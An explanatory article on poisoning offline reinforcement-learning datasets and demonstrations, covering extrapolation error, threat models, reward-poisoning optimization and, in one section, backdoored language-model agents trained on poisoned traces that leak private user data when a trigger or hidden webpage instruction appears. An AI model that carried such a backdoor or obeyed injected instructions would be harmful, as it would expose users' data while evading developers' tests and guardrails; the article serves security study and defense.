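# Poisoning offline reinforcement learning datasets and imitation-learning demonstrations

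## Learning a policy from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) and imitation learning use records of past behavior to train a program to make sequences of decisions. The records may come from human drivers, medical charts, visitors to a website or an earlier version of the program. The program does not act in the world while it learns, so nobody has to try an untrained controller on a road or a patient. But the program depends entirely on the records, and a person who alters them can alter what it learns. Altering them for that purpose is called poisoning.

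### States, actions and returns

A driving log might have ten rows per second, each containing a state, an action and a reward. The state is the information the program will use to choose an action, here the camera image, the speed and the distance to the car ahead. The action is the position of the throttle, brake and steering wheel. The reward is a number that scores the step. A human driver produces no rewards, so an engineer adds them afterwards, for instance one point for each step of safe progress and a large deduction for running a red light. A row's state, action and reward, together with the next row's state, make up one transition. The transitions of a whole drive, or episode, form a trajectory. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) includes a similar simulated log, in which hand-written controllers imitate human drivers and each state is a 48-by-48-pixel color image from the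 driver's seat.

A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over the possible actions. Its quality depends on the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount this sum by multiplying each reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty ten seconds (100 steps) ahead in the driving log counts for a little over a third of its original value.

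The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. At an amber light, braking may have a higher Q-value than accelerating even though it gives up some immediate reward, because accelerating makes a large penalty likely a second later.

In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and observing the rewards. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driving agent that accelerates at a red light, receives a negative reward and changes its policy. An offline agent has to infer the same lesson from a fixed dataset produced by another policy, called the behavior policy.

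### Behavior cloning

The simplest way to use the log is behavior cloning, which trains the policy to copy the driver. This is supervised learning, with the state s as the input and the recorded action a as the correct answer. *Expert or not?* (2025) describes the basic version, in which training minimizes the average of (π(s) − a)², the squared difference between the policy's output π(s) and the recorded action. If the driver turned the wheel by 4 degrees and the policy outputs 7, that row contributes a squared error of 9.

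Rewards and next states do not appear in this formula. An attacker who rewrites the reward column of a driving log therefore has no effect on plain behavior cloning, while one who changes the steering angles changes the actions the policy is trained to reproduce. The formula also does not distinguish good drivers from bad ones. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) points out that the result depends heavily on who or what collected the data.

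### Extrapolation error

Offline RL uses the rewards to improve on the recorded behavior. Suppose one group of drives in the log goes from A to B and another from B to C. No driver went from A to C, but an algorithm that knows what each state is worth can join the two halves, a property that Fu and colleagues call stitching. To get there, most offline algorithms estimate Q-values, and the standard recipe, Q-learning, trains a neural network so that Q(s, a) approaches the target

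r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, a device known as bootstrapping. Information about a distant penalty travels backward through the log in this way, one step at a time.

Bootstrapping also spreads errors. The maximum covers every possible action, including those that the log never shows in s′. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the network overestimates the value of one of these actions, the maximum selects that estimate, and bootstrapping carries it into the values of earlier states.

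For example, suppose safe driving earns 1 point per step and γ = 0.9, so staying in lane is worth 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). Nobody in the log swerved onto the shoulder at full speed. The true value of doing so is −50, but the network has no data on it and happens to output 14. The target for the previous step then becomes 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6 instead of 10, and the target for the step before that becomes 13.24. The finished policy swerves because it picks the action with the highest Q-value.

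Fujimoto and Gu use the term extrapolation error for such misjudged values of state-action pairs outside the dataset. An online learner would swerve once, receive the penalty and revise its estimate. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) stresses that offline learning lacks this self-correction. It adds that because neural networks are smooth functions, raising the values of neighboring actions may raise the overestimated value further.

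Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, and its size surprised them. They took DDPG, a common online algorithm that in principle can learn from anyone's data, and trained it without any interaction on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first contained everything an agent had experienced over a million steps of deliberately noisy exploration, which should give good coverage (how well a dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit). The second was the stream of data from another DDPG agent that was learning at the same time, so both agents trained on identical transitions. The third was a million transitions from an expert. In all three settings, the offline agent did markedly worse than the agent that had gathered the data, and in the shared-data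 setting this happened in every trial. Even on expert data, the offline agent soon drifted to actions that the expert never took and whose values it could only guess. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn.

### Four algorithms and the idea of pessimism

Four algorithms recur throughout the research on poisoned datasets, and they deal with extrapolation error differently.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presents conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty to the training of the Q-values. The penalty lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favors and raises those of recorded actions, so the policy no longer prefers an action because of a high estimate that no data supports. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, the policy's estimated value is with high probability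 no greater than its true value.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates unrecorded actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, use an expectile, a kind of lopsided average, to estimate how good the better recorded actions in a state are. At a setting of 0.9, the loss penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. IQL then trains the policy by behavior cloning, weighting each recorded action by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), which grows with the action's advantage over the state's estimated value V(s).

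TD3+BC, by Fujimoto and Gu, adds a behavior-cloning term to the policy update of TD3, an existing online algorithm. The policy maximizes λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², so a high Q-value has to outweigh the squared distance between the policy's action and the driver's recorded action a. TD3+BC also rescales the states but makes no other changes to TD3.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy without Q-values. It uses a sequence model, of the type used for language, to predict each recorded action from the preceding states and actions and from the return-to-go, which is the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the trajectory. At test time, the user sets a high target return, and the model outputs actions that accompanied such returns in the data. After each step, the program lowers the target by the reward received.

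CQL, IQL and TD3+BC are all pessimistic, meaning that they either assign low value to actions the data do not support or avoid those actions. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, use the word more narrowly, for methods like CQL that lower the values, and class IQL and TD3+BC as policy constraints. The broader sense is more useful here because both approaches keep the learned policy close to the recorded behavior. Researchers introduced pessimism to cope with missing data, but it can also help an algorithm learn a good policy when the recorded rewards are wrong.

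A policy that must stay near the data will also stay near an attacker's data. The effect of a changed reward depends on the algorithm. In CQL, IQL and TD3+BC, it alters the Q-values, and bootstrapping spreads the change to earlier states. In Decision Transformer, it alters the return-to-go of the step where the reward changed and of every earlier step in the trajectory.

### The D4RL benchmark

Most experiments on these algorithms, and on attacks against them, use D4RL, a collection of tasks that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator for measuring how well the trained policy performs. The most common tasks involve three simulated walking robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

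The dataset names describe the skill of the behavior policy. For "medium", Fu and colleagues trained an agent online with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, stopped training early and recorded a million steps from the partially trained agent. Chen and colleagues put such a policy's score at roughly one-third of an expert's. According to DI-engine's documentation, *D4RL (MuJoCo)*, the "expert" data for the walking robots consist of a million samples from a SAC agent trained to expert level. "Medium-expert" mixes the two in equal parts, and "medium-replay" contains everything the agent experienced while training to the medium level. In the Adroit tasks, which use a simulated robot hand, "human" means 25 demonstrations per task by a person, and "expert" means data from a policy that started from demonstrations and improved through reinforcement learning.

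Scores are scaled so that 0 is the average return of random actions and 100 is the average return of a reference expert. An attack that lowers a policy's score from 60 to 30 therefore removes half of its improvement over random actions.

Such scores depend considerably on the dataset. On HalfCheetah's medium data, all generated by one policy, Chen and colleagues report 43.1 for behavior cloning and 44.4 for CQL. On medium-replay, behavior cloning scores 4.3 and CQL 46.2, because behavior cloning copies bad actions along with good ones, whereas CQL can use the rewards to distinguish them.

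D4RL is "still the default offline RL benchmark", according to *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), but it relies on simulator software that nobody maintains any longer. *Minari* regenerates D4RL's navigation and manipulation datasets on current software and adds new locomotion data. A label such as "medium" does not always mean the same skill level in both collections. Behavior cloning scores 95.2 on the new HalfCheetah "medium" set, even though the new reference expert earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's, so the new medium agent is far more skilled than the old one. On the new HalfCheetah expert set, behavior cloning scores 105.6, against 65.2 for CQL and 50.0 for TD3+BC, with settings that Younis and colleagues had not tuned for these data. When the data come from an expert, value learning may add little and could make the policy worse.

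### What an attacker wants

Attackers who poison a dataset can pursue different aims, and it is worth keeping these apart, because success means something different for each.

The attacker's crudest aim is to make the trained policy earn a low return, no matter how it fails. The car may brake at random or drift out of its lane. A developer who tests the car before release has a fair chance of noticing these failures.

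An attacker may instead want to force a target policy, which is a specific behavior chosen in advance. For example, the car might always take the road past a certain shop but otherwise drive well. Success is measured by how closely the learned policy matches the target, and the loss of return can be small.

With a backdoor, the learned behavior appears only when a trigger is present, such as a small sign at the roadside. Gong and colleagues express this aim as minimizing the sum of two distances. The first is between the poisoned policy and a normal policy in ordinary states, and the second is between the poisoned policy and a deliberately bad one in states that contain the trigger. Tests in ordinary conditions measure only the first distance, which the attacker keeps small. The aims can overlap, since Gong and colleagues' backdoor is also an attack on performance, though one that takes effect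 only when the trigger is present.

Poisoning is a special case of corruption, which is any alteration of the data, random or deliberate. A failing sensor can corrupt a driving log, and so can a clerk who mislabels rewards. Yang and colleagues give the example of people who score a language model's answers wrongly, some by mistake and some on purpose. A single altered row may look the same either way, but the difference is large over many rows. Independent random errors partly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses which rows to change, and how, so that all the changes push the policy in one direction. An algorithm that tolerates random noise in a given share of its data may therefore still fail when an attacker controls the same share.

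Attacks on a finished policy are a separate subject. In these attacks, the training data are clean, and the adversary interferes with what the policy observes after deployment, for example by putting a misleading sticker on a road sign. Yang and colleagues also distinguish training-time from testing-time robustness, and note that much of the earlier work on robust offline RL concerned testing-time robustness. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because someone with access to the dataset must plant the backdoor before training and someone must present the trigger after deployment.

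## Who can alter the data, and what they can change

A backdoor attacker needs access to the data before training, and many people have some. In a driving dataset, for example, the driver chooses the actions, other road users influence what is recorded, an engineer adds the rewards, a publisher packages the files, and someone may merge them into a larger collection. The developer who downloads the result may know none of these people, who have different kinds of access and could do different kinds of damage.

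### From collection to training

The recorded agent, whether a person or a program, chooses the actions, which affect the states that follow. A driver who wanted to poison the log could brake hard whenever a certain billboard came into view. The logging software would record the braking like any other action, and no file would show signs of tampering. The driver has less influence on the rewards, because the engineer assigns them later by a fixed rule.

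Anyone who controls part of the environment can influence the recorded data without controlling the agent being recorded. If the data comes from a car, another motorist can cut in front of it. If it comes from a program that browses the web, the environment includes every page the program opens, and each page's owner decides what the program sees there. Such an attacker has to induce the recorded agent to take the wrong action, and may never learn whether the recording became training data.

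Publishers and maintainers have the widest access, since they can rewrite any field of any row, delete trajectories or invent new ones. For example, Hugging Face hosts datasets and models, and its LeRobot project provides software for recording and sharing robot data. The company's *community_dataset_v1* pools such recordings, and one 7.8-gigabyte folder in it lists 17 updates and a single contributor, a staff account. Anyone who stole that account's password could alter the recordings as freely as its owner. The update history would preserve evidence of the change, but developers would see it only if they checked.

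A contributor to a pooled collection has complete control over a small part of it. Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* combines 791 datasets from 235 volunteers, so the average contributor supplies about 0.4% of the datasets. The share can be much larger for a developer who trains on only one type of robot. The collection covers 46 types, or about 17 datasets per type on average, and three of those 17 might come from the same person.

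### What a threat model specifies

In security research, a threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The previous section covered the attacker's aims, which are a low return, a target policy or a backdoor. The rest of the threat model covers the attacker's access and knowledge, and two attacks with the same success rate can require very different amounts of either.

The most important factor is which fields the attacker can change. Editing rewards, for example, has no effect on plain behavior cloning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes observations but leaves the recorded actions correct, so a reviewer who checks only the actions finds nothing wrong.

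An attacker may also be restricted in which reward values they can use. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier backdoor attacks assumed the attacker could set rewards to anything, and used values far outside the environment's natural range. Those attacks fail once the training system enforces that range. If genuine rewards in the driving log run from −20 to 1, a developer can find a reward of 500 with one line of code, but the same check would miss an attacker who swaps some of the −20s and 1s.

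A threat model also has to state how much of the data the attacker can change, and in what unit. A poisoning rate of 1% may refer to rows, episodes or whole demonstrations, which are very different amounts of access.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the learner. White-box access lets them read the model's parameters and compute which edits would change the policy most, while black-box access lets them see only its outputs. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, 2025) describes a backdoor attack that needs only simple edits to the demonstrations before training and black-box access to the finished policy. In BAFFLE, the attacker edits an offline dataset without knowing which algorithm will learn from it. Such attacks are more worrying than white-box ones because someone who publishes a dataset rarely knows who will download it or what they will train.

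A defense's guarantee is most useful if it holds against an attacker who knows everything, because it then also covers weaker attackers.

A backdoor attack also depends on whether the attacker can present the trigger after deployment. Kalra's attacker applies a fixed, predetermined pattern to the policy's input. A person could put up a sign on a public road, but arranging a pattern in the joint angles of a robot inside a locked factory is harder. An attacker who cannot reach the deployed system can still lower its return or force a target policy by poisoning the data, because those attacks need no trigger.

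### Trajectory-level and transition-level poisoning

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) defines two ways to count an attacker's changes and links each to when the attacker has access.

In trajectory-level poisoning, the attacker interferes while the data is being collected. Liu and colleagues assume this attacker knows the environment fully, observes everything that has happened so far and can replace transitions at any number of time steps. An alteration at one step can affect all later steps. If an attacker makes a car turn left at step 40, every later row shows a street the car would not otherwise have entered. Liu and colleagues therefore count the whole trajectory as one change, however many of its rows differ.

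In transition-level poisoning, the attacker edits the data after collection, so changing the steering angle in row 40 has no effect on row 41, which still shows the original street. Each altered row counts as one change.

Both definitions have the same form. For a clean dataset D and a budget of r changes, the possible poisoned datasets are

B(D, r) = {D̃ : |D ⊖ D̃| ≤ r},

where |D ⊖ D̃| is the smallest number of additions, deletions and alterations that turn D into D̃. The unit is a trajectory in one definition and a transition in the other. Neither definition limits how large a single alteration may be.

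Suppose a dataset has 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, or a million transitions. With a budget of r = 10, a trajectory-level attacker can affect up to 10,000 transitions (1% of the data), while a transition-level attacker can affect ten (0.001%). Percentages can also mislead, because an attacker who edits one transition in every trajectory has altered 0.1% of the transitions but 100% of the trajectories.

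Changes to r transitions can affect at most r trajectories, so protection against r changed trajectories also covers r changed transitions, but the reverse does not hold. A certificate guarantees a policy's behavior up to a stated number of changes, so it matters whether that number counts trajectories or transitions.

The unit for counting changes depends less on when the attacker has access to the data than Liu and colleagues' terms suggest. A dishonest publisher acts after collection but can still replace entire trajectories, and so can a contributor who fabricates a recording at home. Counting changes by trajectory therefore suits both attackers better.

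Detection also depends on when the attacker gains access to the data. If the attacker edits row 40 after it is recorded, its next state may no longer match the state in row 41, and a consistency check could find the mismatch. A poisoned trajectory from a real drive has no such mismatch, because the events in it happened.

### An attack through a third-party agent

*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) criticizes leading backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning for assuming that the attacker can read, or even write, the victim's parameters, observations or rewards. Its own attack, the Supply-Chain Backdoor (SCAB), needs no such access. Developers often train an agent by letting it play against or alongside ready-made agents from the internet, and the SCAB attacker supplies one of these.

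The malicious agent takes only actions that the environment permits. After showing the trigger, it behaves so that the victim receives a reward for a bad habit. In a racing game, for example, a malicious opponent could weave in an unusual pattern and then let the victim overtake whenever the victim drives onto the grass. The reward for overtaking would be genuine, and the victim's own learning algorithm would link the weaving to driving onto the grass. After deployment, an opponent that weaves in the same way could send the victim off the track.

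*Fox in the Henhouse* reports that corrupting 3% of the data produced a peak attack success rate above 90% and reduced the victim's returns by 80%. The peak rate is for the most successful case, not a typical one.

SCAB attacks online training, although its abstract refers to poisoning the dataset. That dataset consists of the experiences the victim gathers while it trains with the malicious agent. The 3% is therefore not directly comparable with the poisoning rates of offline attacks, which measure how much of a fixed dataset an attacker has altered.

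An offline version of SCAB is plausible, because a developer could record games with a malicious agent and later train a policy on the log. It might be weaker than the online attack, because an online victim that starts to pick up the bad habit repeats it and receives more of the misleading rewards, whereas a log contains a fixed number of examples. If the recorded player rarely drove onto the grass after the trigger, a pessimistic algorithm would be unlikely to learn the habit. However, an offline learner cannot discover by experiment that driving onto the grass usually loses the race, which might help the attack.

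### Poisoned traces for language-model agents

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) experimented with recorded data for language-model agents, which browse websites or use software tools for a user. Developers improve these agents by fine-tuning them on traces, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions. To save the cost of human demonstrations, many developers have a strong "teacher" model produce the traces and train a smaller "student" on them. This supervised fine-tuning is behavior cloning with a language model as the policy.

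The study covers three ways to plant a backdoor. In direct poisoning, the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies traces in which a harmless-looking trigger precedes a malicious action. In the second, the attacker publishes a model that already contains the backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. In the third, environment poisoning, the attacker controls a webpage or tool that the teacher uses while collecting traces. Hidden instructions there cause the teacher to take the malicious action, and its trace enters the student's training data without the attacker needing access to the dataset.

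In all three settings, Boisvert and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the format of the agent's observations and which actions the agent can take, but does not need the agent's parameters or the details of the training run. The main malicious action is sending private user data to an outside server. The agent should otherwise complete its task as usual, so that nobody notices the attack.

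Boisvert and colleagues used τ-Bench, which tests customer-service agents that work with software tools, and WebArena, which tests agents that navigate websites. The main experiments used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The attack success rate is the share of test tasks in which the agent leaks data when the trigger is present.

| Attack | Benchmark | Poisoned share of the fine-tuning data | Attack success |
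|---|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning | τ-Bench | 100 of 4,000 traces (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Direct poisoning | WebArena | 454 of about 45,000 recorded steps (1%) | 99.1% |
| Model with existing backdoor | τ-Bench | none | above 90% |
| Model with existing backdoor | WebArena | none | 100% |
| Environment poisoning | τ-Bench | 200 of 4,000 traces (5%) | 100% |
| Environment poisoning | WebArena | 1,242 of about 54,000 samples (2.3%) | 91.7% |

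The effect of direct poisoning does not grow in proportion to the amount. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, but 100 produced 97%. On WebArena, 225 poisoned steps, or 0.5% of the data, were the fewest that had any effect. A filter that removes a fifth of the poisoned traces could stop an attack near such a threshold, but would do little against an attacker who supplied twice as many.

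Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the τ-Bench traces poisoned, the attack succeeded in 47% of tasks on a 3-billion-parameter model and in more than 99% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

For environment poisoning, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself. An agent may obey a malicious instruction on a webpage even without poisoned training, a weakness known as prompt injection. To see what the training added, Boisvert and colleagues measured how often the student obeyed the same instruction with and without the poisoned fine-tuning. On τ-Bench, it obeyed in 17% of tasks without the fine-tuning and 100% with it. On WebArena, the rates were 41% and 92%.

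Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. On τ-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 23% of tasks before fine-tuning and 44% after fine-tuning on traces from the poisoned environment. A developer comparing these figures would conclude that the new data had helped, which is true for ordinary tasks.

Further training did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues took a poisoned τ-Bench model and trained it online on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. Its task success rose by about 10 percentage points in three passes, while attack success stayed at 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent never lost any reward for leaking data.

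Four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, also performed poorly. None of them flagged more than 8% of the malicious samples in the directly poisoned data. The best result was on traces from the poisoned web environment, where one guardrail flagged 69% of the malicious samples with no false alarms. Removing these would still leave more than 370 of the 1,242. Boisvert and colleagues consider this enough for an attack, because 225 samples had an effect in the direct-poisoning experiment. But that experiment used a different dataset and trigger, and success only began to rise above zero at 225 samples, so the comparison doesn't show how well the attack would work after filtering.

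A method that examines changes in the model's weights detected every attack on the models with existing backdoors. But it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks, which makes it useless in practice.

The web results in particular are limited because Boisvert and colleagues had to give the agent the ability to send data to an outside server, which it originally lacked. They argue that deployed agents increasingly have such tools. In another experiment, the malicious action was to navigate to the attacker's website. This attack succeeded in 69% of tasks, but the agent then completed only 5% of its assignments, which a user would quickly notice. The attack stays hidden only if the agent can still finish its task despite the malicious action.

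### How open robot collections accept data

Developers pool robot recordings from many sources, as they do with these traces. The recordings are harder to verify than most simulated datasets because nobody can exactly repeat a volunteer's session of moving blocks with a robot arm. By contrast, Fu and colleagues generated much of D4RL by running programs in simulators, so another team can repeat the process and compare the results.

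The guidelines in Hugging Face's *community dataset v1* help make the data usable by asking contributors to use the LeRobot file format, name features and camera views consistently, run quality validation checks and describe each task precisely. Malicious demonstrations could follow all of these rules, with clear images, correct file names and accurate task descriptions, and still include a small sticker on the table whenever the arm makes a particular wrong movement. Attacks on robot models that take images and language as input use similar triggers.

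Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* identifies curation as the next challenge as more people record robot data, and the maintainers describe the third community collection as cleaned and organized. Cleaning can remove broken files and failed demonstrations, and it may remove some poisoned ones by chance. A version history allows a developer to detect edits made after upload, but it cannot show whether a demonstration was honest when the contributor recorded it.

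### How realistic the attacks are

Researchers disagree about how much access a backdoor attacker needs. Vyas, Caron and colleagues write in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that existing backdoor research on deep reinforcement learning covers only training-time attacks that require full access to the training pipeline. That is a fair objection to attacks that alter rewards while an online agent learns, but it applies less well to offline learning, where the training data are a file that a developer may have downloaded from strangers. Kalra's attacker needs to edit only the demonstrations, and the attacker described by Boisvert and colleagues needs only a webpage that the teacher visits.

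For offline learning, supplying enough poisoned data may be the harder requirement. The average LeRobot contributor supplies 0.4% of the data, slightly below the 0.5% at which direct poisoning began to work on WebArena and well below the 2.5% that gave reliable success on τ-Bench. The comparison is rough because the units and the learners differ. Someone with several accounts could supply more, and a developer who selects data for a single type of robot may unintentionally increase an attacker's share. A maintainer, or someone who steals the maintainer's password, is not limited to a contributor's share.

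The public evidence for these attacks comes mainly from laboratories. Boisvert and colleagues used controlled synthetic environments, without live systems or real user data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers published up to April 2026. It cites two cases as confirmation that attackers exploit agents in the real world, but neither is a case of poisoned training data. One is an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed, and the other is a vulnerability in a browser extension for Anthropic's model Claude.

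Chu also lists three "production incidents", but describes them as things an attacker can do, without dates or victims. They involve an agent's long-term memory, a compromised partner agent and a malicious tool, and again none involves a poisoned training set. The survey is a limited guide to how often such poisoning happens because it covers only agents based on language models. Its search method also excludes most security-conference talks, company advisories and red-team reports, where a real incident would probably appear first.

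## Forcing a chosen policy by editing recorded rewards

An attacker who can change only the rewards in a dataset may still be able to choose the policy that a learner adopts. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* ("batch" is an older word for offline), Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) showed how an attacker can pick a target policy and find the smallest change to the rewards that makes that policy the best one according to the data.

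### The attack as an optimization problem

The learner in this attack estimates a model of the environment from the dataset, then computes the best policy for that model. In the tabular case, where the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the estimated reward R̂(s, a) is the average of the rewards recorded for action a in state s. The estimated probability P̂(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of records of action a in state s where the next state was s′. The attacker has the whole dataset and knows how the learner makes these estimates.

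Let r⁰ be the list of original rewards, r the edited list and π† the target policy. The attacker minimizes

‖r − r⁰‖

under three constraints, which apply to every state s and action a:

- R̂(s, a) = the average of the edited rewards recorded for (s, a)
- Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π†(s′)), summed over the next states s′
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every action a other than π†(s)

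The first two constraints describe how the learner turns rewards into Q-values. The third requires the target action's Q-value to exceed that of every alternative by a margin ε, which rules out ties. The attacker chooses how to measure the change to the rewards, for example by the sum of the absolute changes or by the square root of the sum of their squares.

This problem is convex, so any solution that no small adjustment can improve is the best overall. Q-values normally depend on a maximum over actions, which would make the problem non-convex. But the attacker knows which action must have the highest Q-value in each state, so Ma and colleagues replace the maximum with the Q-value of that target action. The attack doesn't change states or actions, so P̂ is fixed. All the constraints are then linear in the unknowns, and standard software can find the attack that changes the rewards least.

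### Why rarely recorded actions are cheap to promote

Suppose a dataset has a single state and two actions, A and B. It contains 90 records of A with a mean reward of 1.0 and 10 records of B with a mean reward of 0.5. The attacker wants B to be better than A by 0.1. Both actions lead back to the same state, so only their mean rewards matter, and the attacker has to shift the gap between them by 0.6.

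Raising each of B's 10 rewards by 0.6 requires a total absolute change of 6. Lowering each of A's 90 rewards by 0.6 has the same effect on the gap but requires a total change of 54. An attacker can therefore promote a rarely recorded action with a small total change, provided the learner does not use pessimism and treats averages of 10 and 90 records as equally reliable.

The form of the attack depends on the measure of change. Under total absolute change, the attacker could also add all 6 points to one of B's records, since the total would be the same, but a reward above 6 would be easy to spot. Under the square root of the summed squares, the best attack changes all 100 records slightly, raising each of B's rewards by 0.54 and lowering each of A's by 0.06.

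A limit on rewards increases the total change the attacker has to make. If no reward may exceed 1, the attacker can raise B's mean by only 0.5, which takes a total change of 5 to B's rewards. The attacker has to get the remaining 0.1 by lowering A's rewards by a total of 9, which brings the overall change to 14.

Ma and colleagues also give bounds that let an attacker estimate in advance how much the recorded rewards must change. Let Δ be the target action's largest shortfall in any state, including the margin. The total absolute change is at least ½(1 − γ)Δ times the number of records of the rarest state-action pair, and at most ½(1 + γ)Δ times the size of the dataset. In the example, Δ is 0.6, and with γ = 0.9 the bounds are 0.3 and 57. The actual change of 6 lies between them, but the range is too wide to be of much use to a defender.

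### Experiments in mazes and with a simulated vehicle

In one of Ma and colleagues' mazes, the agent loses 1 point for entering an ordinary cell and 10 for a gray one, and gains 2 for reaching the goal. The best policy takes a detour around the gray cells, but the attacker wanted the agent to go straight through two of them. When the attack minimized the total absolute change in rewards, it edited only one, adding 3.27 to the action "go up" in the goal cell. Once the agent reaches the goal, it stays there forever, and originally it earned nothing more. After the edit, it could earn the new reward repeatedly, so the benefit of arriving sooner outweighed the two 10-point penalties. A range check would catch this edit, because no genuine reward in the maze exceeds 2.

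In a second maze with two goals, the attacker steered the agent to the more distant one by changing the rewards of 12 of the 124 state-action pairs. Some attacks have to change every reward. In a two-state example with four records, the attacker wanted the agent to learn the reverse of the best policy with a margin of 1, and the smallest change that achieved this swapped every 0 and 1 in the reward column.

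Ma and colleagues apply the same idea to linear-quadratic control, a standard engineering setting with continuous states and actions. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and each step has a quadratic penalty in place of a reward. The best policy has the form a = Ks + k, where the matrix K determines how strongly the controller reacts to the state and k is a constant. An attacker can impose only policies that are optimal for some quadratic penalty.

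The attack is also harder to compute. The learner fits the penalty under its own constraints, so the attacker has to solve one optimization problem nested inside another. Ma and colleagues impose the learner's constraints on the attacker's problem instead, which makes it convex but stricter, so the attack may change the rewards more than necessary.

One test used a simulated vehicle with 400 recorded steps of random driving. The policy learned from clean data drove the vehicle to the point (0, 0), and the policy learned from poisoned data drove it close to (0, 1). Poisoning mainly changed k and barely changed K, so the vehicle steered as before but toward a different destination. The version of the attack that minimized total absolute change edited 10 of the 400 rewards (2.5%). The absolute changes summed to 5.44, about 0.3% of the summed absolute values of the original rewards.

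These results assume that the attacker knows the learner's exact method and that the learner is simple enough to write down as equations. With neural networks, the constraints are no longer linear. An attacker who only wants a low return, as in the policy contrast attack, does not need such an exact calculation.

### Several learners

Many datasets record several agents at once, such as cars at a junction or players in a game. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who edits every agent's rewards. This is difficult because one agent's best action may depend on what the others do.

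Their attacker avoids this by making the target policy a dominant-strategy equilibrium. In every state, each agent's target action is better than its alternatives by a fixed margin, whatever the other agents choose. An agent can find this action without predicting the others' choices, and the attacker needs to assume only that agents never choose an action that is always worse than some alternative. As in the single-agent problem, a linear program finds the edits with the smallest total absolute change.

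Attacking each agent separately can waste effort. Wu and colleagues give this example, in which each cell shows the rewards of player 1 and player 2:

| | Player 2 takes action 1 | Player 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 takes action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 is already dominant for both players, so an attacker who wants both to choose it doesn't need to edit any rewards. A single-agent attack ignores player 2's actions and compares only player 1's rewards, which are 3 or 1 for action 1 and 2 or 0 for action 2. If enough of the logged rewards are 1s and 2s, action 2 has the higher average, and the attacker makes unnecessary edits.

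Wu and colleagues' attack also covers learners that calculate confidence intervals. The target must then be dominant in every game that is plausible given the data. The attack is possible if the margin is at most 2b − (H + 1)ρ, where rewards lie between −b and b, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ρ is the half-width of the widest confidence interval for a reward. More records narrow the intervals, so an attack that is impossible on a small dataset can become possible on a larger one.

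In the worst case, the total change an attacker must make to the rewards grows exponentially with the number of agents, because the attacker has to edit rewards for every combination of the other agents' actions. This growth doesn't necessarily protect the agents, because the attack also requires the dataset to contain every combination of actions in every state, and the size of such a dataset grows exponentially too. In Wu and colleagues' worst-case example, the lower bound on the average change per recorded reward stays the same however many agents there are.

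The requirement that the log contain every combination may be a greater obstacle in practice, since few real logs would meet it. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) drops this requirement for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker settles for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by deviating alone. This condition is weaker than dominance, so the attacker has to assume that the players look for such an equilibrium.

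### Preference labels in place of rewards

Datasets for training language models often have no reward column. Instead, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these labels and then use it to train the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labeled pairs without a reward model. When the pairs come from a fixed dataset, the training is called offline RLHF, and a dishonest annotator can poison the dataset by flipping labels.

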